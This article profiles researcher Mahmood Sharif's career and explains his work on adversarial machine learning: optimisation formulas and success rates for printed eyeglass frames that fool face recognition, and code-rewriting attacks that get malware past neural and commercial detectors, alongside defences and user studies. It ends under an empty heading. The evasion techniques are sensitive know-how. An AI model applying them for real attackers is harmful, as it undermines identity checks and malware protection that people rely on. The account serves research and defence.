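# Mahmood Sharif: career and research from Carnegie Mellon to Tel Aviv University

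## Education, positions and honours

Mahmood Sharif is a computer-security researcher and an associate professor in the School of Computer Science and AI at Tel Aviv University. He works mainly on the security of machine learning, including how an attacker can make a trained system give wrong answers and how its designers can prevent that. He also studies what computer users understand about their own security and what they do about it. His best-known result is from 2016, when he and three co-authors showed that a person wearing printed eyeglass frames could mislead face-recognition software.

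Sharif has been an associate professor at Tel Aviv University since July 2025, according to his staff directory entry, *Prof. Mahmood Sharif*. Before that, he was a senior lecturer there from October 2021, a rank roughly equivalent to assistant professor in the United States. Several other pages are out of date, including his personal website, *Mahmood Sharif*, which still lists him as a senior lecturer.

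### Adversarial examples

Much of Sharif's work is about classifiers, which are programs that assign an input to one of several classes. A classifier might match a photograph to a person's name, or sort a file as malicious or harmless. Many current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and give each class a probability. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that the classifier gets it wrong.

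In his doctoral thesis, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them* (2019), Sharif used a photograph of a lion to show how slight changes to an image's pixels can mislead a neural network. The network gave "lion" a probability of 0.99 for the original photograph and "pelican" a probability of 0.97 for the altered one. The two pictures look alike to a person. Sharif also printed the pixel-by-pixel difference between them, which is almost entirely black because every difference is close to zero.

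Random noise of that size would rarely turn a lion into a pelican. The change comes from a calculation. Sharif used a method by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, which starts from a picture x and a wrong class t and looks for the smallest change r such that the network assigns x + r to t. "Smallest" needs a measure, and researchers usually take an Lp-norm, one of a family of formulas for the distance between the changed input and the original:

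‖r‖p = (Σ |rᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

Here rᵢ is the change to the i-th number in the input. With p = 2, the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance. The L∞-norm is the largest single change, and "L0" by convention means the number of entries that changed.

A later version of the attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, makes the mechanism easier to see. Write s(c) for the raw score that the network gives to class c when it looks at x + r. The attacker then searches for the r that minimises, roughly,

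[the highest s(c) among all classes c other than t] − s(t) + κ‖r‖₂

The first two terms together measure how far the score for "pelican" is below the highest score for any other class, and they drop below zero once "pelican" scores highest. The last term penalises large changes, and the number κ sets how heavily. The attacker's computer calculates which way to change each pixel to lower the total, changes them all slightly, and repeats. If any wrong answer will do, the attacker instead minimises how far the score for the correct class is above the highest score for any other class. In face recognition, Sharif calls the first kind of attack impersonation, where the system mistakes the attacker for a particular person, and the second kind dodging, where it mistakes the attacker for anyone else.

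To compute those nudges directly, the attacker has to know the network's internal workings, which security researchers call the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and so has to find a good direction by trial and error, or prepare the example on a different network and hope that it also misleads the target. Attacks in both settings are evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples against a system that has already been trained. The phrase "inference-time" in the thesis title refers to this same stage, when the model is in use.

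Sharif's thesis grew out of a complaint about this literature. Most earlier attacks were designed to make changes with a small Lp-norm and relied on the attacker having complete control of the input. A person in front of a camera can choose what to wear but cannot set pixel values. A small Lp-norm is also an unreliable sign of a successful attack, because people can see some small-norm changes, and rotating an image can mislead a classifier despite changing many pixel values by a lot. Sharif therefore called for attacks that also meet other conditions. For instance, a printed pattern must work from different angles, and an altered malicious program must still run.

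### From Haifa to Tel Aviv

Sharif earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at the University of Haifa. He entered the bachelor's through the Etgar programme and completed the master's *summa cum laude*. His one publication from before the doctorate, listed in the computer-science bibliography dblp, is a 2013 paper with Orr Dunkelman and Margarita Osadchy on using facial attributes to authenticate people while preserving their privacy. He was presumably already interested in using faces for security before he began trying to fool the systems that recognise them.

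Sharif moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for his doctorate, in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering. He also belonged to CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute, and to CUPS, its laboratory for usable privacy and security. His thesis is dated December 2019, and in its acknowledgements he thanked the collaborators of "the last five years", so he probably started in about 2014. The thesis covers four projects: the eyeglass attack on face recognition, an attack on malware detectors, a general method for producing adversarial examples that meet several conditions at once, and a defence in which differently trained classifiers vote. He listed funding from the National Science Foundation, the National Security Agency and a research grant on cyber deception, along with gifts from Google, Nvidia, Lockheed Martin and NATO.

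He then spent about two years in industry, in the research groups of NortonLifeLock, which sells antivirus software, and VMware, whose software runs many virtual computers on one machine. The announcement for his June 2020 lecture at the Technion in Haifa still gave Carnegie Mellon as his affiliation. VMware Research still listed him as an affiliated researcher after he had left for Tel Aviv in October 2021 and become a senior lecturer.

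At Tel Aviv he leads the PLUS (Privacy, Learning, Usability, and Security) Group. Its members study how computer security and privacy intersect with machine learning and human behaviour. As a student, Sharif had much the same interests.

### Advisers and co-authors

Two Carnegie Mellon professors, Lujo Bauer and Nicolas Christin, jointly advised Sharif's doctorate and co-chaired his thesis committee. The other members were Matt Fredrikson, also of Carnegie Mellon, and Michael Reiter, then at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Sharif thanked Fredrikson for his feedback and noted that the two had not collaborated closely on a research project. Reiter co-authored every project in the thesis.

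Up to March 2025, dblp lists 26 papers by Sharif in journals, conferences and workshops, excluding preprints. Bauer is a co-author of 13 of them, Reiter of eight and Christin of four. All eight papers with Reiter are about attacks on machine-learning systems or resistance to them. Three of the four with Christin are about computer users, and the other is about lists of censored websites. Bauer took part in both kinds of work.

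Sharif also continued to work with Bauer and Reiter after the doctorate. The three published four papers together between 2022 and 2024, after Sharif's move to Tel Aviv, all with Keane Lucas and Weiran Lin as co-authors. Lucas had already worked with Sharif on the malware attack from the thesis, the conference version of which appeared in 2021. Sruti Bhagavatula was an earlier co-author, on the 2016 eyeglasses paper, its 2019 successor and a 2018 study of how people value their privacy.

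### Fellowships and awards

Sharif received two fellowships as a doctoral student. One, listed in the RSA Conference speaker biography *Mahmood Sharif* from those years, was a CyLab Presidential Fellowship from the institute where he did his research. It helped pay for his thesis work.

The other was the Symantec Research Labs Graduate Fellowship of 2018. Symantec, a cybersecurity company, gave three nationally that year. Carroll (2018) reported in *Mahmood Sharif Named 2018 Symantec Fellow* that the company looked for students with a record of innovative research of practical value in its industries. Sharif received $20,000 to continue his research in collaboration with Symantec, and an internship there with an experienced researcher as his mentor. He was the seventh Carnegie Mellon graduate student to win the fellowship since 2007. The thesis thanks a "NortonLifeLock Research Group Fellowship"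 instead, but this is probably the same award, because Symantec changed its name to NortonLifeLock in late 2019. If so, the fellowship links him to one of his two later employers.

The Maof Fellowship, which he received in 2021, pays for an academic post. According to Tel Aviv University's *Scholarships*, it is meant to encourage Israeli universities to hire outstanding lecturers from the country's Arab sector. The Kahanoff Foundation and the Planning and Budgeting Committee of Israel's Council for Higher Education each pay half, and one of the committee's sub-committees chooses the fellows. The money covers a first appointment in Israel for three years. In return, the university must commit to funding the post from its regular budget afterwards.

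In 2023 Sharif won an Intel Rising Star Faculty Award, one of 15 recipients and one of three working outside the United States. Intel gives the award to early-career academics whose research might change the industry, and also considers innovative teaching. It hopes the award will lead to lasting collaborations with its senior engineers. Intel (2023) described Sharif's subject more broadly than he had in his thesis, including data privacy, the difficulty of explaining a system's decisions, and the possibility that a system treats some people unfairly, as well as adversarial examples.

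### Committee service and public statements

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where programme committees of fellow researchers decide which papers to accept. Sharif began serving on these committees in 2018, for workshops on usable security, privacy in the electronic society, and language processing for internet freedom. That year he also served on the student committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Among larger conferences, he lists the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (2021 to 2023 and 2025), Financial Cryptography and Data Security (2022), and the USENIX Security Symposium (2022 and 2023). In 2024 he served on the main committee of the IEEE symposium and on the committees of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence and a newer IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

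Sharif described his aims most fully for a general audience when he received the Symantec fellowship. He told Carroll that he wanted to understand the forms that evasion attacks can take and then build better algorithms against them. He also wanted to use machine learning for defence. Most defences, Carroll explained, either react to an attack or predict risk over a long period. Sharif wanted warnings a few seconds ahead. A security provider would learn what a user's normal browsing looks like and watch for a shift towards the behaviour that usually comes before an encounter with malicious content. At that point, Sharif said, "I should intervene", for example by interrupting the connection. The obvious drawback is that the provider has to observe what people do online.

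Two years later, he devoted half of his Technion lecture to each of the same two aims. Sharif (2020), in *The Security of Machine Learning in the Real World*, said that the practical implications of adversarial examples had "remained largely unknown" when he began. In the second half he argued that defences work better when people are willing to adopt them and use them as intended, and that fitting a defence to the individual user can make it both more effective and less intrusive. His two examples were the prediction of exposure to malicious content and a system to determine how comfortable a person is with online tracking. More recently he has turned to medical data. Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Mahmood Sharif*, a profile on a digital medicine site, mentions work on defences that would let institutions share such data without giving up patients' privacy.

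Sharif's public record is almost entirely technical, consisting of papers, talks about them and short descriptions of his research. When he speaks of making systems "more secure and safe", he is referring to protection against attackers, not to the wider debate about the risks of advanced AI.

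## Doctoral research on misleading face recognition

Sharif objected to attacks with a small Lp-norm on practical grounds. In one experiment in his thesis, he let a simulated attacker alter every pixel of a face in a digital photograph. The attack misled the network for all 20 people he tried, and it changed each pixel of the face by only 1.7 on average, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. But printing a pattern and scanning it back in shifted each pixel by 22.9 on average, so the printer's errors would have obscured the attack's changes even if someone could repaint a face that precisely.

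### The eyeglass frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif and his three co-authors tried to mislead face recognition by changing only the colours of a pair of glasses. They chose a thick frame that the eyewear industry calls a "geek" frame, which covers about 6.5% of the image. A computer picked the colours, and the researchers printed the front of the frame on glossy paper, for about 22 cents, and stuck it onto real glasses. Because many people wear glasses, an attacker could plausibly blame any failure on the system.

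To impersonate a person t, the attacker looks for the colour pattern r that minimises

Σ Loss(x + r, t) + κ₁·TV(r) + κ₂·NPS(r)

The sum runs over a few dozen photographs x of the attacker. Loss(x + r, t) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to t, so it falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1. Using many photographs favours patterns that still work when the attacker's pose or expression changes a little. The program also moves the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees at each step, because real glasses slip. For dodging, the attacker replaces the first term with −Loss(x + r, own name), which lowers the probability of the attacker's own name.

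TV stands for total variation:

TV(r) = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

This adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low gives smooth patches of colour, which look more natural and can be captured reliably by a camera.

The non-printability score (NPS) of a single pixel is the product of the distances between its colour and each colour the printer can produce. If shades of grey run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and a printer can produce only 0.2 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.5 scores |0.5 − 0.2| × |0.5 − 0.8| = 0.09. A pixel of 0.75 scores 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275, and a pixel of 0.8 scores zero. Minimising the score therefore pulls each pixel towards a printable shade, whichever suits the attack. The researchers found their printer's actual colours by printing and photographing a palette, then cut the list to 30 to save time. With κ₁ = 0.15 and κ₂ = 0.25, a full run of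 300 steps took about four and a half hours on a 2015 laptop.

### Who could pass for whom

The team started from a network by Parkhi and colleagues that recognised 2,622 celebrities and did better than people on a standard benchmark. Its training had not included the researchers, so it would always have misidentified them, making dodging meaningless. They therefore kept most of its layers and trained a new final stage on about 40 photographs per person. One version recognised ten people and another 143. Both included Sharif and two collaborators and were about 97% accurate.

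These three then put on the printed frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The table shows the share of photographs in which each attack worked. The last column counts only impersonations in which the target's probability was above 0.85 for the ten-person network or 0.90 for the 143-person network, thresholds that an operator might set to keep impostors out.

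| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Collaborator A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | Collaborator B | 97% | Sharif | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | Sharif (larger frames) | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Collaborator A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Collaborator B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
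| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was easier, as expected, because any wrong identity counted as success. Sharif was an exception. With the standard frames, he could not dodge the ten-person network in any photograph, and he succeeded only with more conspicuous frames that covered 10% of the image. He suspected that the network associated glasses of any kind with him because he was the only one of the ten who wore them in the training photographs. An impersonation that works one time in six might still open a door that allows unlimited attempts, but it would be of little use against a surveillance camera.

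These results come from three people, all involved in the research, against networks whose inner workings they knew. The team also ran a small black-box test on Face++, a commercial service, which they trained on the same ten people. Face++ returned only the three most likely names, with scores. The attackers' program started with 25 randomly coloured pairs of frames and repeatedly adjusted them towards the best-scoring ones. If the target's name was not among the three, the program first aimed for someone whose name was. All four impersonations worked in each of three runs, with the average number of queries ranging from 25 to 134 depending on the attacker and target. The researchers did not print these frames, so the result applies to an attacker who can submit digital images directly.

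### A network that designs the frames

The 2016 frames were smooth and printable, but nothing in the formula made them look like glasses someone would buy. Sharif tried adding rules for this, such as requiring symmetrical patterns, with little success. Many real frames are not symmetrical. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018; published in a journal in 2019) replaced the rules with examples of real frames.

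Their method builds on generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other. A generator turns 25 random numbers into a picture of eyeglass frames, and a discriminator learns to tell these pictures from real designs. The researchers collected 8,340 usable pictures of glasses from the web and transferred their colours and textures to one fixed frame shape. They then added the face-recognition network, which stays unchanged throughout. At each step the generator moves in the direction

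d = κ·d₁ + (1 − κ)·d₂

where d₁ makes the frames more convincing to the discriminator and d₂ makes them more misleading to the face recogniser. The researchers scaled the two directions to the same length and set κ to 0.25, so misleading the recogniser counted three times as much as realism.

For the physical tests, Sharif and the same two collaborators attached the printed patterns to 3D-printed glasses and wore them against four networks, two of them based on a different design, OpenFace. With the generated patterns, they dodged recognition in an average of 97% of video frames, compared with 67% using the 2016 method. For impersonation, the averages were 68% and 31%. Sharif's own results changed the most. When he tried to dodge recognition, the 2016 method now failed completely on three of the four networks, while the new patterns worked in at least 81% of video frames on each. For impersonation,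 the 2016 method failed on all four, and the new patterns worked in between 28% and 100% of video frames.

The old method probably did worse here than in 2016 partly because the networks had improved. Before the new tests, the team found that ordinary-looking glasses with no attack in them made the 143-person network misidentify people 27% of the time. Adding pictures of people in glasses to the training data cut the figure to 5%. Some of the dodging success in 2016 may therefore have come from networks that had seen too few people in glasses. When an impersonation failed, mostly because the colours were too extreme to print, the researchers drew another target at random, so the impersonation average covers only 12 of the 22 targets they tried. One of those 12 impersonations worked in only 3% of video frames.

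The later tests also varied the lighting, which the 2016 study had held steady, from about the level of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. The researchers built a model of how light changes the printed colours into the training. Dodging then worked 96% of the time and impersonation 61%. Other experiments measured transferability, meaning how often an adversarial example made for one model also misleads another, which matters to an attacker who does not know which system is in use. Video frames that dodged the VGG networks, which were based on Parkhi's design, also dodged the OpenFace networks 44% to 52% of the time, but only 20% to 28% of those that dodged the OpenFace networks also dodged the VGG ones.

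To find out whether the frames looked real, the team showed 301 people online a mixture of real and generated patterns and asked which were real. Participants marked 61% of the real patterns as real. For patterns from physical attacks, the figures were 45% for the generator's and 34% for the 2016 method's. The best 14% of the generator's physical patterns did as well as the better half of the real ones. The participants saw flat pictures of frames, all in the same shape, so the study did not test whether a guard would notice the glasses on someone's face.

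### The argument against Lp-norms

If no formula captures "looks like ordinary glasses", perhaps none of the usual formulas captures "looks the same as before" either. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, made that case. They began with the usual test of whether an altered image x̂ is close enough to the original x:

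D(x, x̂) ≤ ε

Here D is usually an Lp-norm of the difference and ε is a threshold. This condition can stand in for human judgement only if it is both necessary (every altered image that looks the same to a person meets it) and sufficient (every altered image that meets it looks the same to a person).

Earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues provided the evidence that a change need not have a small norm for a picture to look the same to a person. They misled networks by slightly shifting and rotating small pictures. In two of their examples, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers in the picture changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1, yet a person still sees the same dog or horse. An attacker who searches only among small-norm changes will never find these examples, and a defence that covers only such changes can fail against them.

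The team's own studies, with 399 participants, provided evidence against sufficiency. Each participant labelled 25 images, which were unaltered, altered to mislead a network in the usual way, or altered to mislead people as well. The two kinds of alteration were about the same size, as measured by the norm being tested. For L0, a member of the team edited the digits by hand.

| Norm and images | Correct labels, unaltered | Altered to mislead the network | Altered to mislead people too |
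|---|---|---|---|
| L0, handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, animals and vehicles | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, animals and vehicles | 91% | 79% | 36% |

This matters most for adversarial training, in which developers make a model more resistant to adversarial examples by training it on them, labelled with their original class. If some of those images look like something else to people, the model learns to classify them differently from how people would. The authors claimed only that the usual thresholds allow visible changes, not that published adversarial examples contained them.

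Loose thresholds may explain some of these results, but not all of them. In the L∞ study, even the alterations meant to be invisible lowered participants' accuracy by 12 percentage points. The threshold there was 0.1, whereas a year later Sharif's thesis treated 8/255, or about 0.03, as typical for the same set of images. Sharif and his co-authors accepted that lower thresholds might be sufficient but warned that they might also rule out successful attacks. Loose thresholds are a weaker explanation for the digits, where the hand-edited images changed slightly fewer pixels than the standard attack did (4.5% against 4.9%). They do not explain the failure of necessity, because a threshold loose enough to admit a rotated horse would admit almost any picture.

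Sharif and colleagues had no replacement for norms. They looked at structural similarity, a common score for how alike two pictures are, with a maximum of 1. A horse and a slightly rotated copy scored 0.36, while a photograph and a version with a different person's face swapped in scored 0.95. They recommended testing attacks on people as well. Others took up the wider point. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) listed the eyeglasses among attacks that are hard even to specify mathematically, and argued that resisting any single simple type of change is probably not enough. Norms are still used, partly because they are easy to compute. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), a paper on norm-based attacks, cites the 2018 critique.

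### Defence by disagreement

Sharif continued to use norms when he turned to defence. *n-ML* (2019), which became the last research chapter of his thesis, is based on n-version programming, a software engineering technique in which several independently written programs do the same job and disagreement between them signals a problem. Networks trained in the ordinary way are poorly suited to this because the same adversarial example often misleads them all into the same wrong answer. Sharif and his co-authors therefore trained their networks to give different wrong answers.

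Each network gets a random rule that maps every class to some other class. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the rule might be

d = [1, 6, 7, 0, 2, 8, 9, 3, 5, 4]

An adversarial example made to pass as class 0 should then be classified as class 1, one made to pass as class 1 should be classified as class 6, and so on. During training, the network learns to give ordinary images their correct labels and adversarial images the labels set by its rule. In an ensemble of moderate size, no two networks assign the same class to adversarial examples with the same target. All the networks vote on each input. If enough agree, the ensemble gives their answer. Otherwise, it flags the input as an attack.

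Sharif reported the clearest success for pictures of animals and vehicles in a black-box setting, where the attacker prepared attack images on ordinary networks. An ensemble of nine networks classified 94.5% of normal images correctly, and no attacks succeeded against it. The best single network without a defence classified 95.4% of normal images correctly. An adversarially trained network classified 87.2% correctly, and 14% of attacks succeeded against it, although it was at a disadvantage because it could not abstain.

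White-box attackers were harder to stop. On traffic signs, where ordinary networks are about 99% accurate, an ensemble of 18 networks kept the attack success rate to 8.2% or less, but its accuracy on normal images fell to between 86% and 93%. The ensemble still performed much better than the other defences in the comparison. All these attacks used perturbations with small norms. The team also tested the defence on face recognition against the eyeglass generator, and the thesis abstract reports that it was more resilient than earlier defences.

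The defence takes more computation to run than a single model because every input goes through five, nine or 18 networks, but even the slowest version was 46 to 199 times faster than two leading methods for detecting attacks. Training each network takes about as long as usual once the adversarial examples exist, but with ten classes the researchers had to make 36 of them for every training image. There is reason for some caution because Sharif's team designed the white-box attacks on its own defence, and his thesis describes several earlier defences that failed once someone else adapted an attack to them.

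### Later assessments and current systems

Surveys generally credit the 2016 paper with starting the study of physical attacks on face recognition, but are more reserved about how well its eyeglass frames worked. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) described the paper as the first investigation of such attacks, and noted that Sharif and his colleagues later called the frames conspicuous. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) credited the frames with "some level of deception". *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) mentions adversarial glasses alongside 3D masks and projected patterns as known ways to attack face recognition.

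The success rates from 2016 and 2019 are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work against a system on sale today. According to *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a face from recognition, flat accessories are less effective against commercial systems, and anti-spoofing checks can detect them. These checks test whether the camera is looking at a real, live face. Printed glasses in the 2016 style would probably do badly against current commercial systems.

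Other physical attacks still work. The same survey describes three-dimensional shapes that reproduce the geometry of a face, which in physical tests got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. Attackers also do not need to know the network's internals. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch, designed only by querying a state-of-the-art recogniser, that hid its wearers' identity in physical trials and also misled a second model. The main obstacle now may be effort, since the newer attacks, according to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), often require special fabrication or equipment, or a separate calculation for each wearer. Sharif's frames also needed a separate calculation for each wearer, but otherwise took only an inkjet printer and scissors.

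## Work with security companies on malware detection and computer users

Sharif's contacts in industry gave him access to problems and data that university researchers rarely have. As an intern at Symantec Research Labs, he studied messages that customers had sent to an antivirus company's support desk. Saurabh Shintre of NortonLifeLock joined his research on detecting malware (software written to do harm). His time at VMware led to work on how to prove that an automatic scheduler in a data centre behaves as it should.

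### Programs that must still run

Adding 1 to every pixel value in a photograph makes no noticeable difference, but adding 1 to a single byte of a program may crash it. A byte is one of the numbers from 0 to 255 that make up a file, and neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated instructions. An attacker disguising a keylogger, which secretly records what a person types, needs it to keep recording and sending the results. Lp-norms, which measure the size of a change, can't show whether the program still works, because a tiny change can break it and a large one can leave its behaviour intact.

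Earlier attacks on malware detectors mostly added data to parts of the file that never run. A defender can blank out those parts before checking the file. When Sharif tried this in his thesis, the success rate of one such attack against a detector fell from 98% to 1%. His own attack instead changed the working code, using software that rewrites a program into equivalent versions, and it still succeeded 91% of the time.

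He tested it on three neural networks that judge Windows programs from their bytes without running them. AvastNet came from researchers at the antivirus company Avast, MalConv came from another research team, and Endgame was a publicly available network similar to MalConv. For the thesis, Sharif trained the first two on a public collection of malware from a Microsoft competition, because the larger collections in earlier studies were proprietary. For *Malware Makeover*, Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021) retrained both on 222,653 harmless and malicious programs that antivirus companies had encountered in practice. The new versions caught about 95% of malware when set to raise a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless programs. The thesis versions had caught 80% and 89%.

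The white-box attack worked even against better detectors. The team tried to disguise 100 malicious programs, ten times each. With the strongest version of the attack, every program got past AvastNet and MalConv at least once, and at least 95% of attempts succeeded against each detector. When the team rewrote the programs at random instead, at most four of the 100 got past any one detector.

Results in the black-box setting were much less stable. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded.

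| Detector | Thesis (2019) | *Malware Makeover* (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| AvastNet | 0% | 87% |
| MalConv | 33% | 92% |
| Endgame | 97% | 56% |

Retraining may explain some of the change for AvastNet and MalConv. The Endgame network was the same both times, so its result presumably changed because the team used different test programs and had revised its attack software. A single black-box figure therefore doesn't reliably show how safe a detector is.

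The researchers also had to show that the altered programs still worked. They checked ten harmless programs by hand, ran the built-in tests of another, and watched ten pieces of malware in an isolated environment, where each tried to reach the same files and internet addresses as before. This is reasonable evidence, but not proof, that every altered program behaves identically.

### Commercial antivirus products

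The team next checked 95 malicious programs with VirusTotal, an online service that runs files through 68 commercial antivirus products. A median of 55 products detected the originals. The median fell to 43 after random rewriting and to between 33 and 36 after the guided attack.

More than half of that drop therefore came from random changes, which probably defeated products that look for fixed patterns of bytes. Much of the rest seems to have come from evading products that use machine learning. Among the products of the 15 vendors that advertised machine learning, the median number of detections fell from 12 to between seven and nine. One popular product classified 85% of the programs from one version of the attack as harmless. Sharif acknowledged that advertising is a weak guide to how a product works. Some of these products may also monitor what a program does once it starts, which the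 attack does nothing to hide.

The attack could also make harmless programs look malicious. One product, which its vendor said relied entirely on machine learning, flagged 78% of the harmless programs that the team had altered with one version of the attack. False alarms are a security problem too, because people who see too many may switch off their protection. Sharif concluded that companies should combine machine learning with other ways of detecting malware, such as rules about what a program's code does.

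### Training detectors on the attacks

In his thesis, Sharif dismissed adversarial training as a defence because the attacks took too long to compute. Blanking out a random quarter of a program's instructions before classifying it was more promising. In his tests, this cut the attack's success rate from at least 83% to at most 20%, with little loss of accuracy. The method did much worse when Lucas, Pai and colleagues retested it in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023). One attack's success rate fell only from 86% to 65%, and the share of ordinary malware that the detector caught fell from 96% to 56%.

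The 2023 team, which included Sharif, returned to adversarial training. With the slowest attack, computing the examples for one pass through the training data would have taken

4,424 seconds × 4 examples × 55,000 batches ≈ 31 years

They shortened the attacks, fixed inefficient code and spread the work over 13 servers, which cut a pass to between one and ten days. The table shows how often three kinds of attack then succeeded against MalConv. The third column gives the best result from training on the kind of attack used in the test.

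| Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on the same kind | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving code within the program | 90% | 5% | 14% |
| Rewriting code in place | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Adding data that never runs | 84% | 30% | 21% |

Training on weak, quick versions of an attack gave most of the protection against stronger ones. Training on randomly altered programs helped little, reducing the code-moving attack's success rate only to 78%.

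Apart from computing time, the main drawback was that the detector missed more ordinary malware. At the usual false-alarm setting, the original network missed 3.9% of it and the network trained on all three attacks missed 8.8%. For a company whose customers mostly meet ordinary malware, that could outweigh the benefit. The retrained network gave some protection against alterations that were not used in its training. It detected 49% of malware altered in these other ways, compared with 23% for the original.

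Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, avoided much of the computation by dropping the requirement that training examples must run. The detector never runs the files, so it can learn from broken ones. The 2023 team had tried a simple form of this idea, but their detector caught only 86% of ordinary malware. The improved method produced detectors that caught more than 95% and kept the strongest attack's success rate below 20%. It used 91% less computation on average than the earlier adversarial training. The researchers also found quick measurements that predicted a detector's resistance well, so they could run the slow attacks only on the most promising candidates.

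### Malware detection in 2025 and 2026

Outside researchers have taken up this work. In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) credited the 2023 paper with pioneering adversarial training for detectors that read raw bytes, but warned that the computing it needs may limit its use. The 2024 method addresses much of this concern.

It is less clear how well such training protects against attacks the defender did not anticipate. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, argued that it works only against the kinds of change included in training, and that producing examples of every kind would take too long. He instead creates artificial examples inside the detector's internal representation of a file, so they never have to be working programs. *REPLICANT* (2026) reported that detectors trained on a varied set of attacks also resisted an attacker that was not used in training,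 though their initial accuracy was somewhat lower. This result weakens Rullo's objection but does not settle it, because it covers only one unseen attacker.

Detectors without such defences remain easy to mislead. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) produced two large sets of altered malware, and 98% of one and 92% of the other got past EMBER, a standard research classifier. They also found that when mislabelled files of this kind made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of altered malware that got past the retrained classifier rose from 26% to 93%. *EMBER2024* (2025) gives researchers a better way to measure the problem, with more than 3.2 million files and a separate test set of malware that is hard to detect.

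Commercial products combine several methods, much as Sharif recommended, but they are still vulnerable. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that most detections by 11 such products depended on a few small regions of the file.

Large language models have added a different approach because they can interpret a program's code. Xuan and Xu (2026), in *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*, built a system that identifies what a malicious program is designed to do. About 87% of the tactics it reported were correct, and it found 86% of those that human experts had documented. Language models can also separate malicious programs from harmless ones, according to *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026). However, models that can take in only a limited amount of text at once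 tend to miss important passages in long programs.

### How people behave and what they report

Even a good malware detector depends on users to install it, heed its warnings and avoid unnecessary risks. Sharif's adviser Nicolas Christin explained the motivation for Sharif's first large study of users in CyLab's *How safe is your online behavior?* (2017). He said that users mostly work with security tools "designed by and for western users", and that the team wanted to know whether this matters.

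In *Self-Confidence Trumps Knowledge*, Sawaya, Sharif and colleagues (2017) surveyed 3,500 people in seven countries about their security habits. They translated an existing questionnaire, the Security Behavior Intentions Scale, into seven languages and checked that the translations still measured the same things reliably. They then used a regression model to estimate how strongly each factor was related to behaviour when the others stayed the same. Behaviour differed between countries, and people's confidence in their knowledge of security mattered more than the knowledge itself.

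If that is right, training that teaches facts without building confidence may change little. But the questionnaire records only what people say they do, and people who rate their own abilities highly may also describe their habits too favorably. This alone could produce part of the link.

Sharif's next project tested the idea he had described to Carroll, of using someone's browsing to predict a threat seconds ahead. In *Predicting Impending Exposure to Malicious Content from User Behavior* (2018), he and his co-authors reported that such predictions could be useful, although difficult to make while a person is still browsing. The team also surveyed the users about themselves and their security habits. The answers helped to forecast who would encounter malicious content over a long period, but even there the users' recorded behaviour was more important. A provider that wants accurate predictions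 therefore has good reason to collect browsing data, and cannot avoid the privacy problem by using questionnaires instead.

The Symantec internship gave Sharif a third kind of evidence, people's own descriptions of suspected computer problems. For *A Field Study of Computer-Security Perceptions Using Anti-Virus Customer-Support Chats* (2019), he and six colleagues obtained 189,272 such descriptions that customers had sent to a large antivirus company between 2015 and 2018. They read and classified 650 of them, noting the problem, the symptoms and the customer's own diagnosis, and then compared these diagnoses with those of experts.

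The two usually agreed, except when the customer suspected an attack, such as malware. Some customers were surprised that they could get malware despite having antivirus software. The study covers only people who asked for help, so it leaves out anyone who never noticed a problem or who dealt with it alone. But the data are more natural than survey answers, because the customers were trying to get a computer fixed and did not know that researchers would read their messages.

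Sharif and colleagues suggested using the findings to automate parts of customer support and to explain security problems more clearly. They also tried to find new trends without reading each message. They expanded the collection to 210,850 descriptions and, as a supplement to the paper explains, used software that sorts terms into a hierarchy of topics without human labels.

### Verifying a job scheduler

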